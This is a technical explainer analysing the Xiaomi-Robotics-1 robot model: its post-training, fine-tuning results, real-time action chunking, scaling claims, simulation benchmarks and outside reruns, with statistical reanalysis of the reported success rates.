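Post-training can also erase some of what the model learned from the hand-held grippers. Because 85% of the samples come from Xiaomi's own robots in homes, post-training does little to preserve skills that appear only in recordings from shops, factories or outdoor spaces. It also includes no state-transition descriptions, so the model is no longer trained on the original kind of prompt.

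The model retains some of what it learned from gripper data, since models with more gripper pre-training still perform better in unfamiliar homes after post-training. However, those tests cover household tasks that also appear in the robot data, where forgetting is least likely. A more direct test would measure the model's error on held-out gripper recordings before and after post-training. Guo and colleagues had such recordings for their pre-training tests but do not report this comparison.

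Xiaomi does not test any of the post-training choices separately. All the models in its comparisons of data and model size went through the same post-training recipe, so the individual effects of the sampling ratio, the aligned frames, the mask and the removal of pauses are unknown. An outside team could compare these choices using its own recordings and Xiaomi's released post-training code. Leaving out the labelled gripper data would be a good first experiment, because it changes only 5% of the samples and would show whether the model needs that data to connect the two stages.

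## Fine-tuning for a new task and running without pauses

After post-training, the model can attempt household jobs like those in Xiaomi's robot recordings. For other jobs, a team records demonstrations on its own robot and trains the model further on them. Guo and colleagues tested this with a few hours of demonstrations per task. Their fine-tuning method also lets the robot keep moving while the model computes the next action chunk.

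### Four tasks missing from the robot data

| Task | What the robot has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | Put a phone and its manual in a box and close the lid | Coordinating two hands |
| Printer refilling | Grasp a stack of paper, hand it over and push it into the tray | Paper bends |
| Laundry loading | Open a washing machine, bring the basket, load the clothes, remove the basket and close the door | Many steps, with driving in between |
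| Box packing | Put five named objects in a box | Choosing the objects named in the instruction |

None of these tasks appears in Xiaomi's own robot data. Guo and colleagues do not rule out that the 100,000 hours of gripper recordings contain similar activities, so pre-training may have included recordings of a person loading a washing machine.

Guo and colleagues recorded 144 hours of demonstrations across the four tasks and took a quarter of each task's data to make a 36-hour version. In the smaller set, printer refilling has the most data, at 10.3 hours, and the other three tasks average about 8.6 hours each. The team fine-tuned one model on all four tasks and gave it ten trials per task. They did the same with π0.5 and their previous model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Xiaomi's project page lists the success rates compared with π0.5.

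| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 144 hours | π0.5, 144 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Printer refilling | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Laundry loading | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Box packing | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

With 36 hours of data, π0.5 had trouble opening the washing machine, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 never completed the laundry task. Box packing was the easiest task for all three models, and they all succeeded every time with 144 hours of data.

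### How much forty trials can settle

The overall figures for 36 hours correspond to 30 successes in 40 trials for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and 16 in 40 for π0.5. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For an observed rate p in n trials, one standard formula (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

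This gives roughly 60–86% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and 26–55% for π0.5. The ranges do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 144 hours, the ranges are 71–93% and 37–67%, which also do not overlap.

Ten trials per task are too few to reliably compare the two models on any one task. The widest gap at 36 hours is in printer refilling, with seven successes against two, but the confidence intervals overlap (40–89% and 6–51%). If the two models were equally good at refilling printers, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time. When Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had four times as much printer data, its success rate dropped from 70% to 60%, a difference of one trial.

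Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded 30 times with 36 hours of data, while π0.5 succeeded 21 times with 144 hours. This is the most useful comparison for a team deciding how much to record. It suggests that Xiaomi's training can replace a good deal of task-specific recording, although the intervals overlap slightly here.

### Who ran the comparison

Xiaomi fine-tuned and tested all three models itself. For π0.5, it started from Physical Intelligence's released base model and followed that company's official fine-tuning protocol, OpenPi. That is a fair default, but Guo and colleagues do not mention searching for the settings that work best for π0.5 on these tasks.

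Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had also already trained on over 7,200 hours of recordings from Xiaomi's robots, while π0.5 had not. If the test robots resembled those in the recordings, π0.5 had to learn a new body and new camera positions from the same few hours of data it used to learn the tasks. The result therefore applies to Xiaomi's robots. A laboratory with a different arm would have to adapt either model to it, so the gap could be smaller.

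Guo and colleagues do not give the batch size or the number of training steps for fine-tuning. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* reports 40,000 steps with a batch size of 2,048 for a task with 338 hours of recordings, which can serve as a starting point. At 30 moments per second, those recordings contain about 36.5 million moments, so training used each one about 2.2 times on average. The same number of passes over 36 hours would take only about 4,300 steps. A small dataset may need more passes, which a team can check by testing saved checkpoints on the robot during training.

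### Partial success

Guo and colleagues also scored each trial by how far the robot got. Each of the five steps in laundry loading is worth 20%, as is each of the five objects in box packing. In the other two tasks, the weights are unequal.

| Phone packing | Weight | Printer refilling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the phone | 10% | Grasp the paper | 20% |
| Place it in the box | 10% | Hand it over | 20% |
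| Grasp the manual | 30% | Insert one end in the tray | 20% |
| Place it in the box | 10% | Insert the whole stack | 30% |
| Grasp the lid | 10% | Return both arms to rest | 10% |
| Close the lid | 30% | | |

With 36 hours of data, average progress was 90% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and 66% for π0.5. Successful trials push these averages up. If every success counts as 100%, the average progress of the failed trials is

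$$\frac{90-75}{100-75}=60\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{66-40}{100-40}\approx 43\%$$

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 failed less often and got further before it failed. In laundry loading it had 80% success and 96% progress, so its two failed trials averaged 80% progress. That would be consistent with loading the clothes and moving the basket away but not closing the door.

The progress score shows a developer which step needs more demonstrations. It is less informative for someone who needs the whole task finished, because packing everything into a phone box but leaving the lid open still scores 70%.

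### Moving while the model computes

The simplest way to run a VLA is synchronously, where the robot carries out part of a chunk, then stops, takes new images and waits for the next chunk. Cai and colleagues measured a wait of 80 milliseconds with Xiaomi-Robotics-0. If the robot carried out 20 actions at 30 per second between waits, it would stand still for about 11% of the time, and its arms would stop and start more than once a second.

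Asynchronous execution removes the pause because the robot keeps following the old chunk while the model computes the new one, but the two chunks may not join smoothly. In the earlier boot example, random noise decided the route, so the old chunk may go left around the boot and the new one right. A robot that switched between them halfway round would jerk sideways, possibly into the boot.

Black, Galliker and Levine of Physical Intelligence introduced a solution called real-time chunking in *Real-time execution of action chunking flow policies* (2025). Their method freezes the actions that the robot will carry out while the model computes a new chunk, and the model fills in the rest of the chunk to match. It needs no extra training. Black, Ren, Equi and colleagues then included the frozen actions in training, in *Training-time action conditioning for efficient real-time chunking* (2025).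 Cai and colleagues modified this training version, and Guo and colleagues used the modified recipe to fine-tune Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

The frozen actions are called committed actions. The DiT receives them without noise, as a prefix to the noisy actions that it has to turn into a movement. If the prefix passes the boot on the left, the continuation that fits it does too.

### How many actions to commit

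The prefix has to cover the whole time that the model needs. At 30 actions per second and a latency of 80 milliseconds, the number of actions that pass is

$$30 \times 0.080 = 2.4$$

The robot can commit only to whole actions, so it needs at least three. Three actions last 100 milliseconds, which leaves a margin of 20 milliseconds. Two would last only 67 milliseconds, so the robot would start a third action from the old chunk that was not used in predicting the new one, and the two chunks might no longer line up.

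Suppose each chunk has 30 actions, numbered 0 to 29, and the robot takes new images after the first 20. The handover then works as follows.

| Time since the new images | Action the robot carries out | Position of that action in the new chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 ms | Old chunk, action 20 | 0 (prefix) |
| 33–67 ms | Old chunk, action 21 | 1 (prefix) |
| 67–100 ms | Old chunk, action 22 | 2 (prefix) |
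| From 100 ms | New chunk, action 3 | 3 onwards |

The new chunk is ready after 80 milliseconds. When action 22 of the old chunk ends, the robot discards actions 23 to 29 and switches to action 3 of the new chunk. Starting the new chunk at action 0 would repeat the last 100 milliseconds of movement.

With Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a team also has to convert the prefix, because the model describes each arm action relative to the gripper's pose when the images were taken. If the old images go with pose T-old and the new ones with T-new, the conversion is

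$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{new}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{old}}\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}}$$

For example, a committed action may have a target 18 centimetres ahead of the gripper's old pose. If the gripper has since moved 12 centimetres forward, the same target is 6 centimetres ahead of the new pose. If the value stayed at 18, the DiT would receive a target 12 centimetres too far forward.

### Latency on other hardware

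The 80-millisecond figure is for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Xiaomi-Robotics-1's latency is unpublished, but it will probably be higher on the same card because the model's DiT has more layers.

Cai and colleagues randomly varied the prefix length between zero and six actions during training, so the model can work with different delays, up to a limit.

| Latency | Actions that pass at 30 per second | Committed actions needed |
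|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 2.4 | 3 |
| 120 ms | 3.6 | 4 |
| 160 ms | 4.8 | 5 |
| 200 ms | 6.0 | 6 |
| 250 ms | 7.5 | 8 (longer than in training) |

A team should measure the delay between taking the images and having the new chunk ready on the robot, and plan for the slowest runs instead of the average. If the delay exceeds 200 milliseconds, the team can use a faster computer or a smaller version of the model, or fine-tune with a longer prefix.

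Asynchronous execution does not make the robot react faster. Suppose a shoe slips just after the robot has taken its images. If the robot takes new images every 20 actions, 667 milliseconds pass before it takes the next ones and another 100 before it acts on them. Taking images every five actions would cut the total to about 267 milliseconds, but the model would have to run four times as often. Cai and colleagues found that the asynchronous versions were slightly less successful at taking apart Lego structures, and blamed slower reactions.

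### Copying the committed actions

Because consecutive actions are similar, the prefix gives the model a shortcut, much as the VLM's candidate movements did in pre-training. A gripper moving at 30 centimetres per second covers one centimetre per action, so three committed actions show its direction and speed. The DiT could ignore the images, continue in a straight line, and be nearly right for most recorded movements.

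The error appears when the robot should change what it is doing. In a towel-folding test, a version with the prefix but without Xiaomi's modifications sometimes picked up several layers of cloth and then repeated the same flinging motion instead of grasping again.

Cai and colleagues limit copying mainly with an attention mask. A noisy action can attend to the images, the instruction, the robot's state and only the few actions just before it. If that window is three actions wide, action 3 can attend to the committed actions 0 to 2, which makes the transition smooth. The only earlier actions that action 6 can attend to are 3 to 5, so it has to get more of its information from the images. Xiaomi calls this a Λ-shaped mask because the permitted connections form a column and a diagonal band in a diagram, like the Greek letter.

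The mask weakens the shortcut but does not remove it. Action 3 takes in information from the prefix in one layer, and action 6 can get it from action 3 in the next. With a window of three, information from the prefix could reach action 29 after nine layers, and the DiT in Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has 16. But the route through the images is shorter, so the model is more likely to learn to use it.

Another change helps the DiT distinguish committed actions from noisy ones. A transformer tracks the order of its tokens by giving each a position number, and Cai and colleagues add 10 to the numbers of the noisy actions. If the committed actions have positions 0, 1 and 2, the next action has position 13 instead of 3. Without the gap, the DiT could treat a noisy action as a committed one.

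They also change the weight of the training samples. Whenever there is a prefix, the model predicts the actions during training, and the flow loss counts for more if the prediction is far from the recorded movement. Suppose that nine samples continue straight on, with an error of 0.02 each, and one turns, with an error of 0.30. With equal weights, the turn has 10% of the influence. With weights in proportion to the error, it has

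$$\frac{0.30}{9\times0.02+0.30}\approx 63\%$$

Cai and colleagues do not give their formula, so the real shift could be larger or smaller. The method risks giving faulty demonstrations more influence, because an incorrect recording can also cause a large error.

According to Xiaomi's project page, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 also randomly masks the prefix during training. The masking hides some of the committed actions but always leaves the last few visible. These are enough for a smooth join, and the masking lets the DiT rely less on a long stretch of past movement.

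Xiaomi did not test each of these changes separately, and Guo and colleagues do not list the settings they used for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Xiaomi made the complete post-training code for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 public in April 2026, so a team can look up the window width and the weighting formula in that code. On the same page, Xiaomi shows Xiaomi-Robotics-0 putting three sets of earbuds in a row into their charging cases after training on 20 hours of demonstrations.

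### Learning in one place and working in another

Guo and colleagues do not say whether they tested the four new tasks in the rooms where they recorded the demonstrations. A later Xiaomi experiment suggests that this matters a great deal. On 2 December 2026, the company released Xiaomi-Robotics-U1, a 34-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images from a robot's head and wrist cameras, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras* (2026). Xiaomi used it to edit demonstrations and trained a policy on the results. 杨 (2026) identifies the policy as Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in *小米发布具身领域模型 Xiaomi-Robotics-U1*.

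The test covered five tasks, each with one to eight hours of real demonstrations: shelving books, boxing a phone, storing condiment bottles, bagging fruit and charging earbuds. 凤凰网's *小米发布Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026) gives the results for environments outside the training data.

| Measure | Original demonstrations only | With edited demonstrations added |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, five tasks | 11.1% | 82.2% |
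| Average progress, five tasks | 48.3% | 93.6% |
| Success on the two tasks with one hour of data | 0% | 88.9% |

None of these reports gives the number of trials. The percentages would fit nine trials per task, with 5 successes in 45 trials without the edited images and 37 in 45 with them. If that is right, the 95% confidence intervals are about 5–24% and 69–91%, and chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

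The 11.1% success rate is a reason for caution when fine-tuning on little data. Even after pre-training on 100,000 hours of gripper data, the model failed nearly nine times out of ten when the surroundings changed. The two tasks with a single hour of data scored zero, but they do not account for all of the failures. The other three tasks must have averaged about 18.5% to bring the overall figure to 11.1%.

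The edits changed the camera images but not the recorded movements. According to Goodtech's *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1*, Xiaomi altered tablecloths, lighting and clutter but preserved the robot's arms and the objects it handled. The recorded path to a bottle therefore stayed correct, and the model received no new examples of how to grasp one. Since the edits were enough to raise success to 82.2%, the model's main weakness was probably recognising the situation rather than producing the movement. Fine-tuning on a few hours of data from one place seems to tie a new skill to how that place looks, such as its tablecloth.

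A team that records nine hours in its own laboratory should therefore not expect the four-task study's 75% in a customer's home, although the two studies are not directly comparable because the tasks, the hours and possibly the rooms differ. The team could spread the recording over many rooms, edit the images or do both. The press reports give no result for the same number of hours recorded in varied rooms, so it is unclear which option is more worth the effort.

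Editing also has drawbacks. Goodtech reports that Xiaomi-Robotics-U1 takes 4.37 seconds to generate a 512 by 512 pixel image on an Nvidia H20 processor. One hour of demonstrations from three cameras at 30 images per second contains 324,000 images, which would take one processor about 390 hours at that rate. Editing one image per second from each camera would take about 13 hours. The views also have to match, since a tablecloth that is red in one camera and blue in another would confuse the policy. On Xiaomi's own test of 336 edits, the model scored 6.54 out of 10 for consistency between views.

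The benefit may also vary with the setting. Le Fil Robotique's *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026), an AI-written summary of Xiaomi's paper, reports that success in simulation rose from 4.4% to 16.3%. That is also nearly a fourfold increase, but the robot still failed about five out of six attempts. Teams can try the method on their own recordings because Xiaomi released the weights and training code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

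### Runs of ten minutes and longer

A household job can last much longer than the tasks in these tests. Guo and colleagues report that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 autonomously packed a suitcase in a run that lasted more than ten minutes and required the robot to move around a room. Xiaomi's project page shows uncut footage of the run. If the model took new images every 20 actions at 30 actions per second, it would have produced about 900 chunks in ten minutes, each without any record of the earlier ones. An open suitcase makes it easier to work without that record, because the images show what is already inside.

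The footage shows that the robot can pack a suitcase, but Guo and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made, how often the robot failed or whether they fine-tuned the model on this task first.

In a November 2026 trial, an agent system built on the model worked in an apartment for over 30 minutes, covering three rooms and more than 50 tasks. An agent system is software that plans a longer job and passes individual tasks to the robot model, so the model does not have to keep track of the whole job. The average was roughly 36 seconds per task, which suggests short tasks such as moving a few objects.

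Long runs are demanding because errors accumulate. If each task succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing 50 in a row would be

$$0.95^{50}\approx 8\%$$

An even chance of completing every task without a failure would require a success rate of about 98.6% per task. The required rate can be lower if an agent system notices failures and tries again. To judge whether the robot could work unattended, a buyer would need to know how often it had to try again, how many of the tasks it completed and whether a person stepped in. None of this can be worked out from the duration and the number of tasks.

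## Testing whether the recipe works

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage of training. After pre-training, they compared its predicted movements with gripper recordings it had not trained on. After post-training, they ran it on robots in unfamiliar surroundings. They also fine-tuned it for four simulation benchmarks, much as they did for phone packing and the other new tasks. Outside teams have since rerun one of the simulation tests.

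### Prediction errors after pre-training

For the data test, Guo and colleagues trained the 5B model separately on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of gripper recordings. They say they used at most a fifth of the full corpus because their computing budget was limited. Each model then generated movements from the images and descriptions in held-out recordings. The error is the average squared difference between those movements and the recorded ones.

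With 2,500 and 5,000 hours of recordings, the error fell at first and then rose as the model began to memorise the recordings, so the team stopped both runs early. With 10,000 and 20,000 hours, the error kept falling throughout training, and it fell faster with 20,000. Teams pre-training on a few thousand hours can guard against memorisation by holding back some recordings and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest error on them.

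To test the effect of model size, Guo and colleagues trained the 2B, 5B and 10B models on the same 20,000 hours of data. Larger models had lower errors, but increasing model size reduced errors less than adding data did. They conclude that a few billion parameters may already be enough for a dataset of this size and that the amount of data is the main limit.

Prediction error is only a rough guide to how well a robot will work. In the earlier boot example, driving the gripper into the boot gave a lower average squared error (0.64) than following either route (1.28). Such choices between routes may be rare in practice. In *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 trained for simulated kitchens and found that the movements it generates from a given set of images are close to a single bell curve, with no separate clusters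 for different routes. Recordings of people in real homes could be more varied.

### Robots in unfamiliar surroundings

The robot tests show more directly whether the gripper data is useful. Guo and colleagues gave each pre-trained model the same post-training, then tested it on four tasks from the post-training data (storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa). The tests took place in new places with new objects, without further training.

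| Model | Gripper data in pre-training | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 5B | None | 26% |
| 5B | 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 5B | 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 5B | 20,000 hours | 75% |
| 2B | 20,000 hours | 61% |
| 10B | 20,000 hours | 79% |

The first 2,500 hours of gripper data bring the largest gain, doubling the success rate. The model without gripper data skipped pre-training entirely, so this comparison measures the effect of the whole pre-training stage, including the extra training time, rather than the recordings alone.

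Results varied most on the shoe-storing task. The 5B model never succeeded without gripper data but succeeded in 75% of attempts with 20,000 hours of it. With that amount, the 2B model reached 58% and the 10B model 92%. Guo and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps most when a task involves a lot of contact with objects. Model size made no clear difference on the sofa-tidying task, where the 5B model scored 80% and the 10B model 77%.

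The technical report does not state how many attempts these percentages represent. The three shoe results would fit 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts, and no smaller number of attempts fits all three. If there were 12, the shoe test would be good evidence that gripper data helps, because chance would produce a gap as wide as 0 versus 9 successes only about once in 3,000 comparisons. It would be weak evidence that larger models do better, because the gap between the 2B and 10B models, 7 versus 11, would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

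The Decoder's headline that more data beats bigger models fits the prediction errors better than the robot results. Increasing the data from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, which is three doublings, raised the robot results by 22 percentage points, or about 7 per doubling. Increasing the model from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters, which is two doublings, raised them by 18 points, or about 9 per doubling. Over the ranges Xiaomi tested, doubling the model therefore helped the robot about as much as doubling the data. However, doubling the data requires thousands more hours of recording, whereas a larger model needs more computation every time it predicts a chunk.

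Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours raised the success rate from 69% to 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, each model would need about 870 attempts, and household tests with a physical robot rarely include that many. The steady rise across all the models is more convincing than any single increase.

It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from more hours or more variety, because Guo and colleagues do not explain how they chose the smaller sets. If they picked recordings at random, the 2,500-hour set would include most of the same kinds of places as the full set, with fewer examples of each. If they left out whole places or tasks, the smaller sets would also be less varied. A team would need an experiment that keeps the total hours fixed and changes the number of homes to decide whether to record longer in ten homes or briefly in a hundred.

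### How far the scaling claim reaches

On its project page, Xiaomi says the robot's success rate rises "steadily and predictably", with "no signs of saturation". The first part of that claim goes further than the data support. For language models, a scaling law is a formula that developers fit to small training runs and use to forecast the results of a larger one. Guo and colleagues neither fit such a formula nor publish a forecast.

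A common form of such a law, written here for the robot's failure rate F after training on D hours, is

$$F(D)=F_\infty+A\,D^{-\alpha}$$

where A and α describe how fast failures fall and F∞ is a floor that no amount of data can remove. Such a floor could come from tasks that require memory or from a gripper that cannot hold a certain object. The table fits the formula to the results for 2,500 and 20,000 hours, once without a floor and once with a floor of 10%.

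| Gripper data | Measured success | Formula without a floor | Formula with a 10% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 hours | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% | 69% | 70% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 100,000 hours | Not published | 85% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 hours | Not published | 92% | 87% |

The versions with and without a floor fit the measured results about equally well. Without a floor, α is about 0.30 and each doubling of the data removes about 19% of the remaining failures. Their predictions differ by only 2 points at 100,000 hours, so the measurements, which show no saturation up to 20,000 hours, are compatible both with continued improvement and with a limit the robot is already approaching.

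Xiaomi has trained a model on all 100,000 hours but reports no comparison with the 20,000-hour model, either in prediction error or on the four household tasks. The 75% score for out-of-the-box use comes from the 20,000-hour model. A score around 85% for the full model on the same tasks would support the claim, while a score still near 75% would suggest that more recordings of the same kind had stopped helping.

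### Evidence from other scaling studies

*ZimaBlue* (2026), from the research group Joy Future Academy, describes a robot test that goes beyond 100,000 hours of training data, although with different data. ZimaBlue is a world-action model, which learns mainly by predicting future video, and most of its data is first-person video of people without records of their movements. The group tested it ten times on each of 12 tasks absent from its training data.

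| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| 300 hours from the robot used in the test | 36.1% |
| 6,000 hours from several kinds of robot | 46.1% |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of video | 66.9% |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of video | 77.8% |

The last doubling added 10.9 points. With about 120 attempts per model, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the result suggests further gains but doesn't prove them. The result also makes the case for gripper recordings less clear, because video without movement records is much easier to collect.

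*UniWAM* (2026) reports a log-linear scaling law for a mixture of human and robot data, in which each doubling of the data brings the same improvement. Its full dataset is about 10,000 hours, half of what Xiaomi used in its scaling tests, so the result doesn't show what happens at 100,000 hours.

The company Generalist worked on scaling with real-world movement data before Xiaomi did. Guo and colleagues cite its reports on GEN-0 (2025) and GEN-1 (2026) as earlier work with hand-held recordings, and *UniWAM* describes GEN-0 as using such recordings to work towards scaling laws. Xiaomi's tests include neither GEN-0 nor GEN-1, so they do not show which company's recipe gets more out of an hour of recording.

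Another objection is that how a model learns from its data matters, as well as how much data it has. *Beyond Data Scaling* (August 2026) argues this using a model called VLAct. Its developers freeze the VLM's vision encoder and the lower half of its language layers while training it on robot data, and they mix in image captions to preserve what it already knows. They also train it with three kinds of action generator at once, because a VLM trained with only one may learn to represent movement in a way that suits only that generator.

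The developers then compared VLAct with other starting points, keeping the action generator, fine-tuning data and training budget the same. VLAct's success rates were 7.6 to 21.4 points higher. Xiaomi's recipe has some of the same ingredients, since it also mixes in images with text and trains the VLM to predict movements itself, alongside the DiT. Xiaomi's scaling tests all use the same recipe, so they show the effect of adding data under that recipe, but not how much a better recipe would have gained from the same hours of data.

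On the RoboDojo benchmark, VLAct reached a success rate of 7.60% using only open data and 16 GPUs, about half of Xiaomi's 13.93%. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), from the carmaker Li Auto, came closer, scoring 17.66 points after pre-training on about 4,200 hours of data, compared with Xiaomi's 20.07 points after more than 100,000 hours. The two models differ in more than the amount of data, because Li Auto's also learned to predict depth, motion and the next subtask. But it reached 88% of Xiaomi's score with about a twenty-fifth of the hours, which suggests that the choice of what a model learns to predict can make up for having much less data.

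### What the simulation benchmarks measure

A benchmark gives every team the same tasks and scores attempts automatically, so teams can run thousands of them. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest average success rate on all four benchmarks in Guo and colleagues' comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Training data for the benchmark | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 24 kitchen tasks for one arm, with new objects | 300 synthetic demonstrations | 74.5% | 72.6% (World2Act) |
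| RoboCasa365 | 50 household tasks, including 16 new combinations of skills | 100 demonstrations per training task | 57.4% | 46.6% (ABot-M0.6) |
| VLABench | New objects, surfaces and wordings, and tasks that need common sense | 500 demonstrations for each of ten tasks | 59.1% | 53.2% (ERVLA) |
| RoboDojo | 42 tasks that test generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and open instructions | Official protocol | 13.93% | 8.80% (Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA) |

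Before each test, Xiaomi trained the model on demonstrations from that benchmark, with the same simulated robot and style of graphics. The scores therefore show how well the model adapts to a new robot and new tasks when given suitable data. A company that connects the general model to its own robot without further training should not expect 57% on household tasks.

The benchmark results also don't show how much the gripper data contributed. The competing models differ from Xiaomi's in network design, earlier training and size, and Guo and colleagues do not report a benchmark score for their own model without the gripper stage. An outside team could run that comparison on RoboCasa365 by training one copy from Xiaomi's released weights and another from the original Qwen3-VL, using the same demonstrations.

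The lead on the original RoboCasa is also small, at 1.9 points. Each model's score comes from 100 attempts at each of 24 tasks. If the two best models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 14% of the time.

### RoboCasa365 and new combinations of skills

RoboCasa365 divides its 50 test tasks into three groups. Atomic tasks need one skill, such as opening a drawer. Composite tasks combine several skills and are split evenly into two groups, those that appear in the training data and those that don't.

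| Task group | Number of tasks | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ABot-M0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, seen in training | 18 | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| Composite, seen in training | 16 | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Composite, not seen in training | 16 | 32.1% | 7.9% |

The two models are almost equal on single skills. About 7.7 points of Xiaomi's 10.8-point overall lead come from the unseen combinations. Broad pre-training should help most there, because the benchmark's demonstrations do not include the whole task. Xiaomi's model still fails at about two thirds of these tasks.

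The introduction of the technical report gives the overall result as 57.6%, while the abstract and the results table give 57.4%. The three groups settle the matter:

$$\frac{18\times80.2+16\times57.1+16\times32.1}{50}\approx 57.4$$

An unseen task can take place in a kitchen the model has already seen. According to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), which describes a rival system, the RoboCasa365 leaderboard results come from tests in the benchmark's pre-training kitchens, not its separate set of target kitchens. The 32.1% therefore measures how well the model recombines skills more than how well it copes with a new room.

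### Where the model trails

VLABench has five tracks. Xiaomi trained on the first, which uses familiar kinds of tasks and objects, and tested on all five with 500 attempts each.

| VLABench track | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ERVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 75.6% | 69.7% |
| New categories of object | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| Common sense | 48.4% | 44.0% |
| Instructions with implied aims | 55.8% | 58.0% |
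| New textures | 62.6% | 47.4% |

The model's largest lead, 15.2 points, is on new textures. It trails by 2.2 points on the instruction track, where it has to work out what a person wants from an indirect request. Its average intention score, which measures how well a model understands the instruction even if it does not finish the task, is also slightly lower, at 69.9 against ERVLA's 70.4. Both gaps are small, and the one on the instruction track could easily be chance. But the pattern fits the training data, in which the appearance of rooms and objects varies widely while the text describes movements and objects literally.

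For VLABench, Xiaomi also changed the recipe by training the model on chain-of-thought labels (written reasoning steps) with a probability of 50%, in addition to the movements. The method comes from ERVLA, which shares several authors with Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The VLABench score therefore comes from a variant of the model that had extra training in reasoning.

RoboDojo is much harder. It reports the rate of complete success and a score that can include partial progress. Xiaomi leads on both measures in four of the five areas.

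| RoboDojo area | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, success | Best other model, success |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 17.00% | 9.33% |
| Precision | 18.83% | 12.00% |
| Long tasks | 23.67% | 14.92% |
| Memory | 6.56% | 12.11% |
| Open instructions | 3.58% | 1.67% |

The memory result follows from the design, because the model receives only the current images. The result for open instructions is more worrying for a general household robot. *RoboDojo* (2026) tests these with eight tasks that have new goals but use skills found in the training data in other contexts. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeds twice as often as the next-best model on these tasks but still fails more than 96% of the time. Xiaomi's project page gives the overall lead on RoboDojo as a relative gain of 58.3%, which is correct but amounts to about five more successes per hundred attempts.

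*Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates with a different approach, in which a general-purpose VLM controls the simulated robot through simple commands, such as moving a gripper a certain distance along one axis. Without any robot training, the VLM succeeded in 35.67% of its attempts on RoboDojo, and in 47.17% when its input included one demonstration per task. These figures are comparable with Xiaomi's only if they cover the same tasks. The method is also slower, because the robot completes each command and stops before the VLM observes the scene again. Still, the result raises the possibility that many RoboDojo failures come from poor decisions rather than a lack of recorded movements.

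### Reruns by outside teams

Two groups have tested the version of the model that Xiaomi trained for RoboCasa365, and both got close to the published success rate of 57.4%. Saied and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Geneva, measured 58.24% over 2,500 attempts. Their results for the three task groups were 81.11%, 58.75% and 32.00%, each within 2 points of Xiaomi's. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, measured 57.5%, or 115 successes in 200 scenes. They also ran four other models on 50 of those scenes, where Xiaomi-Robotics-1 solved 60%, RLDX-1 40% and π0.5 16%. This comparison reproduced the model's large lead over π0.5.

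Saied and colleagues also tested Xiaomi's unexplained choice to use five steps to turn noise into movement. With a single step, overall success fell only from 58.24% to 55.76%. Atomic tasks showed no loss, but success on the familiar composite tasks fell from 58.75% to 52.63%. They then trained a small add-on that predicts the average movement and its spread from one pass through the DiT. It brought overall success back to 57.64% and made the model 1.91 times as fast. Five steps therefore help modestly on longer simulated tasks, and the add-on is a reasonable alternative for a team with a slow computer.

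Both groups report that this version generates 16 actions at a time. Shen and colleagues ran it at 20 actions per second, so each set of 16 lasts 0.8 seconds. These settings apply to the simulated robot and may differ in Xiaomi's tests in real homes.

### Why the simulated robot fails

Shen and colleagues also examined why the model fails. They reviewed 193 failed attempts from a set of 893 and weighted the results to represent the whole set.

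| Cause of failure | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Failed to carry out the movement | 53% |
| Chose the wrong object or place | 24% |
| Lost track of the order of steps or of progress | 19% |
| Ran out of time while still making progress | 3.7% |
| Broke a condition of the task | 0.3% |

In one case, the robot was asked to turn on a stove's rear-left burner but turned the front-left knob. In another, it was asked to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on a cutting board but picked up a knife. In a third, it was asked to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stir, but it began stirring while one piece was still on the counter. A memory failure alone does not explain the broccoli error, since that piece was still outside the pot.

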